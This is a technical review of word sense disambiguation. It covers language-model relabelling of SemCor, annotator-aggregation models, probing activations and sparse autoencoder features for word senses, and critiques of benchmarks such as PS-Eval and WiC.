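| ESCHER | 79.6 | 82.4 | 81.6 |
| ConSeC | 81.6 | 84.1 | 84.1 |

On the original test collection, the gains are 2.4 to 3.4 points with GPT-5.5's labels and 2.0 to 2.5 with Gemma's. On Maru and colleagues' corrected labels, the gains with GPT-5.5's labels rise to between 5.3 and 6.2 points. This makes sense if errors in the original test labels hide part of the improvement. Some of the difference is probably because the original collection includes words with only one sense, which every system gets right. These words are 18% of its items, and leaving them out would raise BEM's gain from 3.4 to about 4.1 points, still well short of 6.2.

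All of the net gain came from less frequent senses. With GPT-5.5's labels, the systems gained 11.7 to 17.6 points on items whose gold label wasn't WordNet's first sense, and lost 0.5 to 3.3 points on the rest. The relabelling reduced the share of first senses in SemCor from 73.7% to 68.1%. Philippov and colleagues conclude that the original annotators had used the first sense too often, and that the systems had learned to do the same.

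Part of the gain might also come from having fewer first senses in the training data. Systems trained on the old labels chose the first sense too often, so this change could help them even if the individual labels were no more accurate. Researchers could measure this effect by retraining the systems on a version of SemCor with the same number of labels changed at random from first senses to other senses.

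### Whether the evidence is circular

Language models chose which test labels to review and also produced the new training labels. So the improvements might only mean that systems agree better with language models, not that the labels are more accurate.

This objection is weakest against the retraining result. The retrained systems matched the original test labels more often, and human annotators made those labels long before these models existed. If the systems had only learned GPT-5.5's quirks, they should have matched the labels less often. The pattern also doesn't suggest that GPT-5.5 was just making SemCor more conventional by choosing common senses, since that would have helped most on first senses.

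Philippov and colleagues also point out that the two relabelling models had almost the same disagreement rates for each part of speech. This is weaker evidence, because two models can both reject 30% of verb labels without rejecting the same ones, and even if they rejected the same ones, they could share a bias.

The models may also have seen the test labels during training, since the labels are public. Philippov and colleagues argue that a model that had memorised them would have given the old answers on the 211 corrected items, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly gave the new ones. But those items were reviewed because GPT-5.5 had rejected the old answers. Any wrong labels it had memorised would not have been flagged, because it would have agreed with them. A better reason to doubt wholesale memorisation is that GPT-5.5 contradicts about 15% of the original labels.

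Memorisation is harder to rule out for Maru and colleagues' corrections, which had been public for years before the current models came out. The lexEN labels are too new to be in the models' training data, but GPT-5.5 selected the items, and the highlighting in the interface may have influenced the reviewers. Claude Fable 5, which came out after the selection, gained 3.3 points from lexEN and GPT-5.5 gained 3.8, so the gain isn't limited to the model that selected the items, though it could reflect a bias that both models share.

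The evidence that the old labels contained many real errors is strong, because it includes a human linguist's review and an improvement on test labels that no language model had touched. The exact size of the language models' lead on lexEN is less certain.

### Turning several annotations into one label

Correcting labels one at a time takes a lot of work. An alternative is to collect several annotations for each item at the start and combine them, most simply by majority vote. If a word has two senses and three annotators are each independently right 80% of the time, the majority is right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 90% of the time. Voting doesn't help if the annotators all tend to make the same mistake, and it gives a careless annotator's label the same weight as a careful one's.

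In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a model that estimates how reliable each annotator is, originally for combining patient histories taken by several doctors. Passonneau and Carpenter applied it to their word senses. It has two sets of unknowns besides the true senses: $\pi_k$, the share of items whose true sense is k, and $\theta_{j,k,l}$, the probability that annotator j answers l when the true sense is k. The second set records an annotator's particular habits, such as often choosing sense 1 when the right answer is sense 6. The calculation goes like this:

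1. Start with a guess at the true senses, such as each item's vote shares. If 15 out of 25 annotators chose sense 1, give it a probability of 0.6.
2. Treat these probabilities as correct, and use them to estimate how common each sense is and how often each annotator confuses one sense with another.
3. Use these estimates to recalculate the probability of each sense for each item. If $z_i$ is the true sense of item i and $y_{ij}$ is annotator j's answer, then

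$$p(z_i = k \mid y) \propto \pi_k \prod_j \theta_{j,k,y_{ij}}$$

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing. The most probable sense becomes the label, and its probability is a measure of certainty.

Passonneau and Carpenter give an example in which the majority answer is less likely to be right than the minority answer. Sense 1 is right for 20% of items and sense 2 for 80%. Two annotators answer "1" and a third answers "2".

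| | If sense 1 is true | If sense 2 is true |
|---|---|---|
| Share of items | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Annotator A answers "1" | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Annotator B answers "1" | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Annotator C answers "2" | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Product | 0.00975 | 0.0768 |

Dividing each product by the sum of the two gives a probability of 0.11 for sense 1 and 0.89 for sense 2. If the senses were equally common, sense 2 would still be ahead with 0.66, because annotator C is more reliable than the other two. The rest of the difference comes from sense 2 being more common. Taking frequency into account is reasonable when the estimates are good, but it makes the model, like a biased annotator, favour the more common sense when the evidence is weak.

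For 42 of the 45 words, at least 80% of the labels had an estimated certainty above 0.99. These included words that trained students had found hard, such as the verb "ask", for which the students' alpha was only 0.20 but 83% of the labels reached 0.99. Passonneau and Carpenter conclude that many cheap labels combined by a model are better than one label from a trained annotator. The cheap labels cost $0.33 per item in total, compared with $0.70 for the trained annotator's label. Outside word senses, Sheshadri and Lease compared several ways of combining labels in 2013 and got the most consistent results from a model of this type, according to *A Bayesian Approach for Sequence Tagging with Crowds* (2018).

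However, high certainty doesn't guarantee a correct label. The model assumes that each item has one true sense and that annotators make mistakes independently. For the verb "meet", the trained annotators' labels differed systematically from the workers' most popular answers. In 19% of the sentences, the trained annotator chose "fill or meet a want or need" and the workers preferred "satisfy a condition or restriction". WordNet 3.1 no longer has the latter sense. More votes can raise the model's certainty in one of these answers, but can't show that the other was wrong.

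Passonneau and Carpenter's model can be nearly certain of one sense even when two fit equally well. Suppose two senses are equally common, and the model has estimated that each of 25 annotators is right 70% of the time. If they split 16 to 9, the model gives the majority sense a probability of 0.997. But if both senses fit the sentence equally well and each annotator picks one at random, a split at least that uneven would still happen 23% of the time, and the model would be at least as certain. Passonneau and Carpenter note that their model leaves out differences in difficulty between items. They suggest giving uncertain labels less weight in scoring, or dropping them from training, but neither would catch these sentences, because the model treats their labels as nearly certain.

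## Reading word senses from model activations with trained probes

Researchers can use a sense-labelled corpus such as SemCor to test whether a model's activations differ between the senses of a word. They usually compare each activation with the average activation for each sense or train a linear classifier for each word.

### Comparing activations with sense averages

Teglia, Tedeschi and Navigli (2025), in *How Much Do Encoder Models Know About Word Senses?*, used averages to study encoders, which are language models that read the text on both sides of a word. The method has three steps:

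1. Run the labelled sentences for a word through the model, and save the activation at that word in a chosen layer.
2. Average the activations for each sense. If $D_s$ is the set of examples labelled with sense s, the average is

$$\mathbf{c}_s = \frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{i \in D_s} \mathbf{x}_i$$

3. For a new sentence with activation **x**, choose the sense whose average has the highest cosine similarity to it:

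$$\cos(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{c}_s) = \frac{\mathbf{x} \cdot \mathbf{c}_s}{\lVert \mathbf{x} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{c}_s \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. Suppose activations had only two entries, and the averages for "field" were (4, 1) for farmland and (1, 3) for physics. A new activation of (3, 2) has a cosine of 0.94 with farmland and 0.79 with physics, so the method labels it as farmland.

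Choosing the sense with the highest cosine is the same as choosing the sense with the highest dot product with $\mathbf{c}_s / \lVert \mathbf{c}_s \rVert$. The method is therefore a linear classifier whose weights come from averaging, and each average gives a candidate feature direction labelled with a word sense.

The approach dates from the early years of BERT, an encoder Google released in 2018. In 2019, Reif and colleagues labelled each use of a word with the sense whose average BERT activations were closest to its own. The same year, Loureiro and Jorge extended the idea to all of WordNet with a system called LMMS.

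Computing a sense's average activation requires at least one labelled example, and an average of one or two examples mostly reflects those particular sentences. The method therefore works poorly for rare senses. In SemCor, only about 59,000 labels are for senses other than a word's first.

LMMS uses WordNet to build vectors for senses that have no examples. According to *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024), which used LMMS with the encoder RoBERTa-Large, such a sense gets the average vector of the other words in its synset. If those words have no examples either, LMMS uses words that share the parent synset, and then every sense in the same lexicographers' file. It then averages the result with a vector for the sense's gloss.

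These borrowed averages can't separate senses that have the same relatives. If neither the "field" of horses nor the "field" of competitors had labelled examples, both could get the same average, and only their glosses would distinguish them.

BEM, one of the supervised systems that Philippov and colleagues retrained, uses glosses more directly, so even a sense without examples has a vector to compare with the word in context. Their updated version, Glite LENS, lost almost nine points when it used a summary vector for the sentence instead of the activations at the target word. This suggests that the word's own position is the right place to look for its sense. But training changes the encoders in both systems, so their scores don't show how much sense information the encoders contained beforehand.

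Labelling errors also move the averages. If annotators confuse two equally common senses equally often in both directions, the two averages move towards each other by the same amount, and the point halfway between them does not move. But if a share e of the examples labelled with sense 1 really have sense 2, and there are no errors the other way, only the average for sense 1 moves, and the halfway point shifts towards sense 2 by e/2 of the distance between the true averages. With e = 0.2, the shift is a tenth of that distance, and some uses of sense 2 will fall on the wrong side. SemCor probably has one-sided errors like these, since its annotators seem to have overused the first sense.

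### Training a classifier for each word

A linear probe can learn to give little weight to parts of the activation that vary for reasons unrelated to meaning, whereas an average includes them all.

The drawback is that the probe needs a lot of data. For the 17 noun senses of "field" and the 768-entry activations of GPT-2 small, it has 17 × 769 = 13,073 numbers to learn. It can almost always fit up to 769 training sentences perfectly, even if their labels are random. High accuracy on the training sentences is therefore no evidence that the activations contain senses.

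Researchers limit this overfitting by penalising large weights, and the choice of penalty affects which neurons appear to matter. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021) describe three penalties in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*. An L1 penalty, on the sum of the weights' absolute values, concentrates the weight on a few neurons. An L2 penalty, on the sum of their squares, spreads it over groups of neurons that vary together. Elastic net combines the two. Probes trained with different penalties could be equally accurate but have weight vectors that point in different directions, so a probe's weight vector isn't necessarily the only direction that could be labelled with the sense.

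A probe gives a probability close to zero to any sense with no training examples, because nothing in training raises that probability. If a word has no labelled sentences, researchers can't train a probe for it and have to use a rule instead, such as choosing WordNet's first sense.

As Sajjad and colleagues point out, probing can only find concepts that someone has already defined or annotated. WordNet has no sense of "mute" for people who choose to stay silent, so a probe trained on its labels couldn't identify this meaning in a model's activations, even if it were clearly distinct there.

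### Choosing a layer

DeBERTa-v3 separated senses best among the encoders that Teglia and colleagues tested. Its seventh and eighth layers, in the middle of the network, were about 15 percentage points more accurate than its output layer. Teglia and colleagues used WordNet and the *Oxford Dictionary of English*, and report that the structure of the sense inventory influenced the results.

By contrast, *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) probes the last layer, which it describes as the most common choice for large language models, on the grounds that this layer should have the richest information about context. If these models resemble DeBERTa-v3, probing only the last layer would underestimate what they represent about senses. The last layers may represent less about senses because they specialise in the model's training task, such as predicting the next word.

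It's not certain that they resemble it. Most current chat models are decoders, which, like GPT-2, read only from left to right. Navigli's 2026 survey, *Is Word Sense Disambiguation Dead in the LLM Era?*, draws on encoders for evidence about separating senses, and on decoders for evidence about choosing and writing definitions. Good definitions from a decoder don't show which of its layers distinguish the senses.

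Differences between layers can also come from how they are measured. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) cites work by Niu and colleagues suggesting that some reported layer effects are artefacts of word position and training dynamics. Comparing average activations by cosine similarity avoids training a probe, but a few neurons with very large values can dominate the result. Sajjad and colleagues note that the variance of neurons differs strikingly between layers, and recommend rescaling each neuron to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Running a layer comparison with and without this rescaling would show how much the result depends on scale.

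### What a probe has to beat

A probe can look accurate without using the context, because many words have one dominant sense. The standard comparison is the most-frequent-sense baseline, which always assigns a word its most common sense in a corpus such as SemCor.

*Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?* (Meconi, Stirpe and colleagues, 2025) reports a baseline of 65.2% on Maru and colleagues' corrected test set, while Philippov and colleagues report 61.3% for nearly the same items and labels. The baseline evidently depends on scoring details, so researchers should score it exactly as they score the probe.

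If the probe's accuracy is a and the baseline's is b, then (a − b)/(1 − b) is the share of the possible improvement over the baseline that the probe achieves. This is the kappa formula with the baseline in place of chance. A probe with 80% accuracy achieves 47% of the possible improvement if the baseline is 62%. One with 96% accuracy achieves only 20% if the baseline is 95%, and it may still miss most uses of the rarer senses. Reporting accuracy separately for each sense would show whether it does.

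Beating the baseline doesn't rule out memorisation. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks to test for it, using probes for properties such as part of speech. Their procedure for parts of speech goes like this:

1. Give each word a random tag, and keep the tag the same wherever the word occurs.
2. Train the probe on these random tags, and test it on new sentences.
3. Subtract its accuracy on the random tags from its accuracy on the real ones. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

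When tags are assigned to words at random, knowing grammar doesn't help, so a probe can only succeed by memorising which word has which tag. If a probe scores 90% on real tags and 85% on random ones, its selectivity is only five percentage points, and the 90% is weak evidence that the activations represent grammar.

This control suits a probe that covers many words, such as one that sorts nouns into places, people and animals. It doesn't suit a probe for "field" alone, because the control would give every sentence the same random tag. Memorising the word would let such a probe do no better than the most-frequent-sense baseline.

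A one-word probe can still recognise documents or topics. To test for this, a researcher could label every use of "field" in a document with the same randomly chosen sense, train the probe on some of each document's sentences and test it on the rest. If the probe does well, it can identify documents, and a high score on real senses may partly reflect that. Training and testing on different documents prevents the probe from scoring well by recognising individual documents.

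Sajjad and colleagues also mention using a network with random weights as a control. For senses, this would be a demanding comparison, since an untrained network may still mix information about neighbouring words into each activation. A probe could then separate "magnetic field" from "wheat field" by detecting the word "magnetic". Only accuracy above what a probe achieves on the untrained network would be evidence of something the model had learned.

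### Information in activations and answers to questions

*What do your logits know?* (2026) stresses that probes measure only whether information is available. Researchers who want to know whether the model uses that information therefore have to intervene, for example by setting the relevant neurons to zero and checking whether the output changes.

Information that a probe can read may also be missing from the model's answers. *When Models Know More Than They Say* found that prompting didn't always reveal what probes could decode about complex analogies. The same could be true of word senses, although analogies are a very different task.

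A model's answers can depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 73.3% when Meconi and colleagues had it copy out the best definition, but only 58.8% when Philippov and colleagues gave it more context and asked for the number of a sense in a fixed format. The test items were almost the same, and the gold labels differed on only about 4% of them. Always choosing the first sense would score 61.6%, so the lower result alone would suggest that the model can't tell senses apart.

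Conversely, a model can answer correctly even if the activation at the word doesn't identify the sense. When asked to choose a definition, it can use the sentence, any text that follows and the candidate definitions, whereas a probe uses only the activation at the word.

### How well models choose senses when asked

Meconi and colleagues tested 16 models. GPT-4o scored 82.3% with no worked examples in the prompt and 83.2% with three, about the same as the 83.0% scored by ConSeC, a specialised system. On the random sample of 400 items described earlier, GPT-4o scored almost nine points below the human expert, a difference of about 35 items. Treating the two scores as independent samples gives a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 13 points for the gap, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

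GPT-4o did better than the specialised systems on uncommon senses. On 370 items from 42 subject areas, where the correct answer is never WordNet's first sense, GPT-4o scored 76.8% and ConSeC 56.6%. GPT-4o also led by 45.6% to 7.4% on items that earlier systems had all missed, but this comparison is unfair to the earlier systems because their failures determined which items were included.

On lexEN, the best 2026 models' accuracy is 27 to 30 points lower on the 307 reviewed items than on the full set. The 95% confidence intervals are about ±0.6 points for the full set and about ±5 points for the 307 reviewed items with fine senses.

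| Model | All 4,861 items | 307 reviewed items, WordNet senses | 307 reviewed items, Glite concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 95.6% | 66.1% | 87.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.2% | 68.1% | 87.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.9% | 64.8% | 86.6% |

The differences between the three models on the full set aren't statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Claude Fable 5's result includes 297 items that its safety filter blocked and Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead.

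The prompts listed senses in order of frequency, so the models could have improved their scores by favouring the first option. Philippov and colleagues tested this on five model configurations by shuffling the list. The accuracy of always choosing the first option fell from 61.6% to 25.2%, but the models' average accuracy fell by only 0.23 points. Position matters more for weak models. In Meconi and colleagues' version of the test, Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy fell from 56.3% to 40.4%.

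The scores of about 65% to 68% on the reviewed items partly reflect how Philippov and colleagues chose those items. Variants of GPT-5.5 had rejected the existing label on every one, so GPT-5.5 was almost certain to be wrong on the 96 items where the lexicographers then kept that label. The published counts imply that it was right on about 190 of the 211 items with new labels but only about 13 of the 96. Even if it had been right on all 211, its overall score would have been only about 73%.

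Claude Fable 5, which was not used to select the 96 items, got about 32 of them right. That's better, but still poor, which suggests that some of these items are hard for models in general or that the two models share mistakes.

Using Glite's broader concepts raised the scores on the reviewed items by 19 to 22 points, compared with an average of 9 to 10 points for random groupings of the same sizes. Most of the models' fine-grained errors were therefore between senses that are close in Glite's lexicographic grouping. With the three public groupings, average accuracy was between 78% and 81%.

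Some fine distinctions are easier for people than for models. In a sentence about potentialities "inherent in the souls of all our children", the lexicographers all chose the sense for an essential characteristic. GPT-5.5 agreed, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 chose a sense for qualities that aren't readily apparent.

### Whether models agree with lexicographers

Philippov and colleagues' comparison of lexicographers and models on the 307 reviewed items gave these average values of Cohen's kappa:

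| Pair | WordNet senses | Glite concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Two lexicographers | 0.600 | 0.805 |
| A lexicographer and a model | 0.549 | 0.812 |
| Two models | 0.788 | 0.932 |

With Glite concepts, a lexicographer agrees with a model about as much as with another lexicographer. Agreement with the models is 0.007 higher, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.024 to 0.037.

A non-significant difference could mean that the sample was too small, so Philippov and colleagues also tested whether the two kinds of agreement were equivalent to within 0.048, half the spread between the lexicographers' own pairs. The test showed equivalence with Glite, the Coarse Sense Inventory and supersenses, but was inconclusive with WordNet Domains. The Glite result is less secure with per-item chance correction, where the interval extends to 0.058, just beyond the margin.

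The models' high agreement with each other doesn't make them more reliable. Their kappa of 0.788 for fine senses means that two models give the same answer on at least 78.8% of items. Both can be right only as often as the less accurate one is, which averages 65% over the three pairs. They must therefore agree on an answer that lexEN counts as wrong on at least about 14% of items, or about 42 of the 307.

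Some of those answers may be defensible, since many lexEN labels are backed by only two lexicographers. But the models have probably learned from much of the same text, including WordNet, and can easily share a mistaken preference. Adding more models that share it to a vote would help little. A probe trained on labels from several models would learn their shared mistakes, and a test set labelled by the same models would count those mistakes as correct.

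## Testing whether sparse autoencoder features separate senses

Unlike probes, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn their features without sense labels. If some of those features still match word senses, that is better evidence than a probe can give that the model itself separates the senses. Before SAEs, researchers tried a similar approach on an older kind of word vector that ignores context.

### Senses inside one word vector

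Systems such as word2vec and GloVe give each word a single vector, whatever sentence it appears in. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, argue that the vector of an ambiguous word is a weighted sum of the vectors its senses would have if they were separate words:

$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{tie}} \approx \alpha_1 \mathbf{v}_{\text{tie1}} + \alpha_2 \mathbf{v}_{\text{tie2}} + \alpha_3 \mathbf{v}_{\text{tie3}} + \cdots$$

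In their theory, a sense's weight is its share of the word's occurrences. A sense that accounts for 2% of uses has a weight of only 0.02, which makes it hard to recover.

They tested this by inventing ambiguous words. They picked random pairs of words, replaced every occurrence of either word in a pair with one new word, and trained a vector for each new word. The cosine similarity between the trained and predicted vectors was about 0.9 when they merged ten pairs and about 0.76 when they merged 30,000. Since two random words rarely have related meanings, the result supports the theory for homonyms more than for closely related senses.

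To find the senses of real words, they used sparse coding, which writes every word's vector as a sum of a few directions from a shared set:

$$\mathbf{v}_w = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \alpha_{w,j}\,\mathbf{A}_j + \boldsymbol{\eta}_w$$

Here the $\mathbf{A}_j$ are the shared directions, which Arora and colleagues call atoms, and $\boldsymbol{\eta}_w$ is the error. They used about 2,000 atoms and allowed each word at most five. An SAE decoder works in much the same way, but on a separate activation for each occurrence of a word.

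The words nearest to an atom give an idea of its meaning. These are the five atoms for "tie" and "spring", with three of the nearest words for each:

| Atoms for "tie" | Atoms for "spring" |
|---|---|
| trousers, blouse, waistcoat | beginning, until, months |
| season, teams, winning | dampers, brakes, suspension |
| scoreline, goalless, equaliser | flower, flowers, flowering |
| wires, cables, wiring | creek, brook, river |
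| operatic, soprano, mezzo | humid, winters, summers |

Several atoms match senses well, including those for the garment and the drawn match for "tie", and the coil and the source of water for "spring". But three of the atoms for "spring" concern the season, and one of the atoms for "tie" concerns opera, which is unrelated to the word. Arora and colleagues say that the last one or two atoms for a word are often mistakes. The atoms are closer to topics than to dictionary senses, and 2,000 of them can't cover all of WordNet's synsets.

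A "police lineup" test compared the program with people. Students described each of the 704 WordNet senses of 200 words with eight related words. A person or program was then given a word and 20 of these descriptions, some belonging to the word and the rest to other words, and had to pick out the right ones. When the program picked four, 65% of its choices were correct and it found 75% of the true senses. Random choices would be right about 18% of the time. The program did about as well as graduate students who weren't native speakers of English.

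This is a fairly easy test of sense separation, because the wrong answers come from other words. A test-taker can recognise that "nocturnal, wing, cave" fits "bat" and "court, lawyer, judge" doesn't without telling two senses of "bat" apart. The program's score also combined the atoms with the whole word vector, so the result doesn't measure the atoms alone.

### How PS-Eval works

Minegishi and colleagues created PS-Eval to test whether SAE features change with a word's meaning in context. They took 1,112 sentence pairs from the Word-in-Context (WiC) dataset, keeping only pairs whose shared word is a single token in GPT-2 small. According to the WiC labels, the shared word has the same meaning in half of the pairs and different meanings in the other half.

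For each pair, the test goes like this:

1. Insert each sentence and its target word into a fixed template, and run it through the language model.
2. Take the activation at the target word and pass it through the SAE.
3. Find the feature with the highest strength in each of the two contexts.
4. Check whether it is the same feature in both.

There are four possible outcomes:

| | WiC label: same meaning | WiC label: different meaning |
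|---|---|---|
| Same top feature | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| Different top features | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

The main scores are

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{TN}{TN+FP}$$

Because the two labels are equally common, accuracy is the average of recall and specificity.

Take three sentences with "space": astronauts walk in outer space, there is a space between someone's teeth, and some people stop at an open space in the jungle. WiC labels the first two uses as different and the last two as the same. If feature 10 is strongest for the astronauts and feature 20 is strongest for both the teeth and the jungle, the astronaut and teeth pair is a true negative, and the teeth and jungle pair is a true positive. If the jungle sentence had its own top feature, number 30, the teeth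 and jungle pair would become a false negative, even though a feature that separated clearings from gaps between teeth would be sensible.

### Results on GPT-2 small and other models

An SAE that other researchers had trained on GPT-2 small had a recall of 0.94 and a specificity of 0.38. This means the top feature was the same in about 523 of the 556 same-meaning pairs, but also in about 345 of the 556 different-meaning pairs. Accuracy was 66%, compared with 50% for guessing.

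Public SAEs for two other models did no better than guessing, scoring 51% on Pythia 70M and 52% on Google's Gemma 2 2B. Gemma 2 2B is more capable than GPT-2 small, so it seems unlikely to represent the senses less well. Its low score may come from its SAE or from relying on the top feature. The choice of words may also matter, since a word that is one token in GPT-2 can be several in another model.

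Minegishi and colleagues trained their own SAEs on GPT-2 small to see what affects the results. Larger dictionaries usually did better:

| Expansion ratio | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at layer 4 | 60.1% | 63.3% | 65.9% | 66.7% | 65.8% |
| Accuracy at layer 6 | 49.8% | 62.0% | 63.7% | 65.5% | 66.9% |

The paper concludes that accuracy levels off at a ratio of about 64. This fits layer 4 but not layer 6, where accuracy was still rising at 128. With 1,112 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of almost three points, so the last few columns aren't enough to determine the best size. By default, these SAEs were also trained on WiC sentences, so they may fit the test text unusually well. SAEs trained on general text had higher recall but lower precision.

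ReLU had the best F1 score of the activation functions, ahead of JumpReLU and TopK. But F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, favours SAEs whose top feature rarely changes. An SAE with the same top feature for every sentence would have an F1 of 0.667, from a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5. One JumpReLU version also scored 0.667 at layer 4, with a recall of 0.995 and a precision of 0.500, so it didn't separate the senses. TopK with k = 384 had a lower F1 of 0.655, but its precision and recall imply an accuracy of 67%. At layer 6 its implied accuracy was only 52%.

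The reported figures for ReLU are inconsistent. Its recall of 0.903 and F1 of 0.762 at layer 4 imply an accuracy of 72%, but the reported accuracy for the same layer and default expansion ratio is 66%. The two results may come from different runs. The discrepancy makes it hard to say how much better ReLU is.

Specificity was higher from about layer 6 onwards. It was also markedly higher for the output of the attention mechanism, which brings in information from other tokens, than for the rest of the layer. Minegishi and colleagues take this as evidence that deeper layers and attention help to distinguish word meanings. This is plausible, but specificity also rises if the top feature changes from sentence to sentence for reasons unrelated to the word's meaning.

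Choosing features at random would give high specificity without separating senses. If one of an SAE's 24,576 features were chosen at random for each sentence, two choices would match on average once in 24,576 pairs, so specificity would be 0.99996. Recall would be almost zero and accuracy would be 50%. (Minegishi and colleagues report a specificity even closer to 1, because they divide by the number of possible pairs of features instead of the number of features.) In the attention experiment, F1 was lower than for the rest of the layer, so part of the gain in specificity may come from instability. At layer 6, accuracy was lower than at layer 4 for every expansion ratio except 128.

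Minegishi and colleagues also compare whole feature vectors. In different-meaning pairs, the SAE features for the two contexts were further apart in cosine distance than the model's original activations. But sparse vectors tend to be further apart than dense ones anyway, so the comparison would also need same-meaning pairs to show that the extra distance reflects meaning.

### Why the strongest feature may not be about meaning

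In the default ReLU setting, an average of 531 features are active, and PS-Eval uses only the strongest. If that feature marked the grammatical role of "space", it could be the strongest for both senses while weaker features separated outer space from a gap. PS-Eval would then count a false positive even though the SAE had separated the senses.

Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the top feature may reflect something unrelated to the word's meaning, and their examples suggest this too. They used the logit lens, which shows the tokens a feature would make more likely as the model's output. For "space", the astronaut feature promoted "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity". The teeth feature promoted "Layout" and "occupied", but also "shuttle".

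The lists for "ball" are less convincing. For a sentence about a formal dance, the top tokens were "oons", "istics", "oon", "antine" and "park". Minegishi and colleagues connect "park" to a social gathering, but these tokens look like endings for "balloons", "ballistics", "balloon", "Ballantine" and "ballpark". The feature probably represents how the string "ball" can continue. For "save", they describe one context as saving data, but the sentence is about putting family photographs in a drawer.

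*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested hundreds of SAEs and found that the most dominant features were systematically less interpretable and more redundant than the others. A feature's dominance is its average share of the total feature strength on an input. This is a more general reason for caution, because PS-Eval's top features probably include many dominant ones, although a feature can be strongest on one word without being dominant on average. The paper didn't test word senses.

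Comparing how strongly a feature responds to different categories would avoid choosing a single winner. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider et al., 2025) does this for parts of speech, named entities and topics, using a score from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for complete separation. On parts of speech, Gemma 2 2B's own neurons scored 0.34 and its SAE features scored 0.54 or 0.60, depending on the SAE's dictionary size. However, a feature active for only one category gets a perfect score even if it was active only once or twice, which favours sparse features. The method could still be useful for word senses if researchers required a minimum number of examples.

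### The labels PS-Eval takes from WiC

The sentences in *WiC* (Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2018) are usage examples from WordNet, the verb lexicon VerbNet and Wiktionary. BabelNet, a resource that links dictionaries, connects the last two to WordNet. A program labelled two uses of a word as the same if they belonged to the same sense and as different otherwise, without anyone reading the sentences to decide on the labels.

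*Word Usage Similarity Estimation with Sentence Representations and Automatic Substitutes* (2019) reports that the creators first removed some close senses, namely sister senses, which share a parent in WordNet, and senses with the same supersense. For "field", this would rule out contrasting the horses in a race with the competitors in a contest, or a wheat field with an oil field. An SAE can therefore score well on PS-Eval without making WordNet's finer distinctions.

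The filter makes the "different" labels more reliable, but it helps less with the "same" labels. WordNet can put quite dissimilar uses under one sense, as with the teeth and the jungle, so some false negatives in PS-Eval may be reasonable distinctions that WordNet doesn't make.

The 80% human agreement that Hauer and Kondrak report for the final dataset is easy to misread as a label error rate of 20%. It measures how often people agreed with each other, and people can disagree about a pair that has a perfectly good label. Suppose each person is independently right with probability r. With two possible answers, they agree with probability

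$$r^2 + (1-r)^2$$

Two people who each judged about 89% of pairs correctly, with independent errors, would agree on only 80% of pairs even if every label were correct. They could also both answer "same" for a pair that the dictionary labels "different", which would raise their agreement but be evidence against the label. To estimate how many labels are wrong, researchers would need to compare the labels with careful human judgments.

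Human agreement of 80% shows that the task isn't trivial. If the two labels are equally common, 80% corresponds to a kappa of 0.6, and the best SAE accuracy in the table above, 67%, corresponds to about 0.34. The human figure is for all of WiC, and the single-token words PS-Eval selects could be easier or harder.

Hauer and Kondrak also found that a simple lookup could identify both senses in about half of WiC's pairs by matching the sentences to WordNet's examples. With random guesses for the other half, it reached 76.1% accuracy, better than the best system at the time. This confirms that WiC's labels record where a lexicographer put each example. For many of the remaining pairs, the labels may depend on BabelNet's links between dictionaries.

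### Shared words and shared meanings

A feature that is active for both river banks and financial banks may simply be responding to the word "bank". Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tried to measure how much this contributes to apparent polysemanticity. They compared activations for four kinds of sentence pair:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" as a lender in both | "bank" as a lender and as a riverside |
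| Different word | a word and its synonym | two unrelated words |

Ait Hou and Hwa took sense labels from SemCor and chose 407 nouns and verbs with at least two senses and at least five sentences for each sense. They tested nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. For each pair of sentences, they measured the cosine similarity between neuron activations at the target word. The neurons were in the MLP layers, which process each token separately.

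In every model, pairs with the same word but different meanings were more similar on average than pairs with the same meaning but different words. In LLaMA-2-70B, for example, the averages were 0.117 and 0.076. To compare layers, Ait Hou and Hwa define

$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{M_{\text{same word}} - M_{\text{same meaning}}}{M_{\text{both}} - M_{\text{neither}}}$$

where each M is an average similarity. The first two are for pairs that share only the word or only the meaning. In GPT-2, $R_{\text{lex}}$ falls from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last.

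If sharing a word adds $F$ to the similarity and sharing a meaning adds $G$, then $R_{\text{lex}} = (F-G)/(F+G)$. The share of similarity due to the word is $F/(F+G) = (1+R_{\text{lex}})/2$, which falls from 87% to about 65%. The lower figure corresponds to an $R_{\text{lex}}$ of 0.29, which should not itself be read as the word's share. An $R_{\text{lex}}$ of zero would mean that word and meaning contributed equally.

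Ait Hou and Hwa argue that the effect isn't just left over from the model's input, where every use of a word starts with the same vector. They note that $R_{\text{lex}}$ is higher in the first layer of the left-to-right models than in the input vectors. But for GPT-2 the difference is small (0.735 versus 0.713), and $R_{\text{lex}}$ is below the input value in every later layer. This looks more like a word identity signal that enters with the input and weakens as the model adds context.

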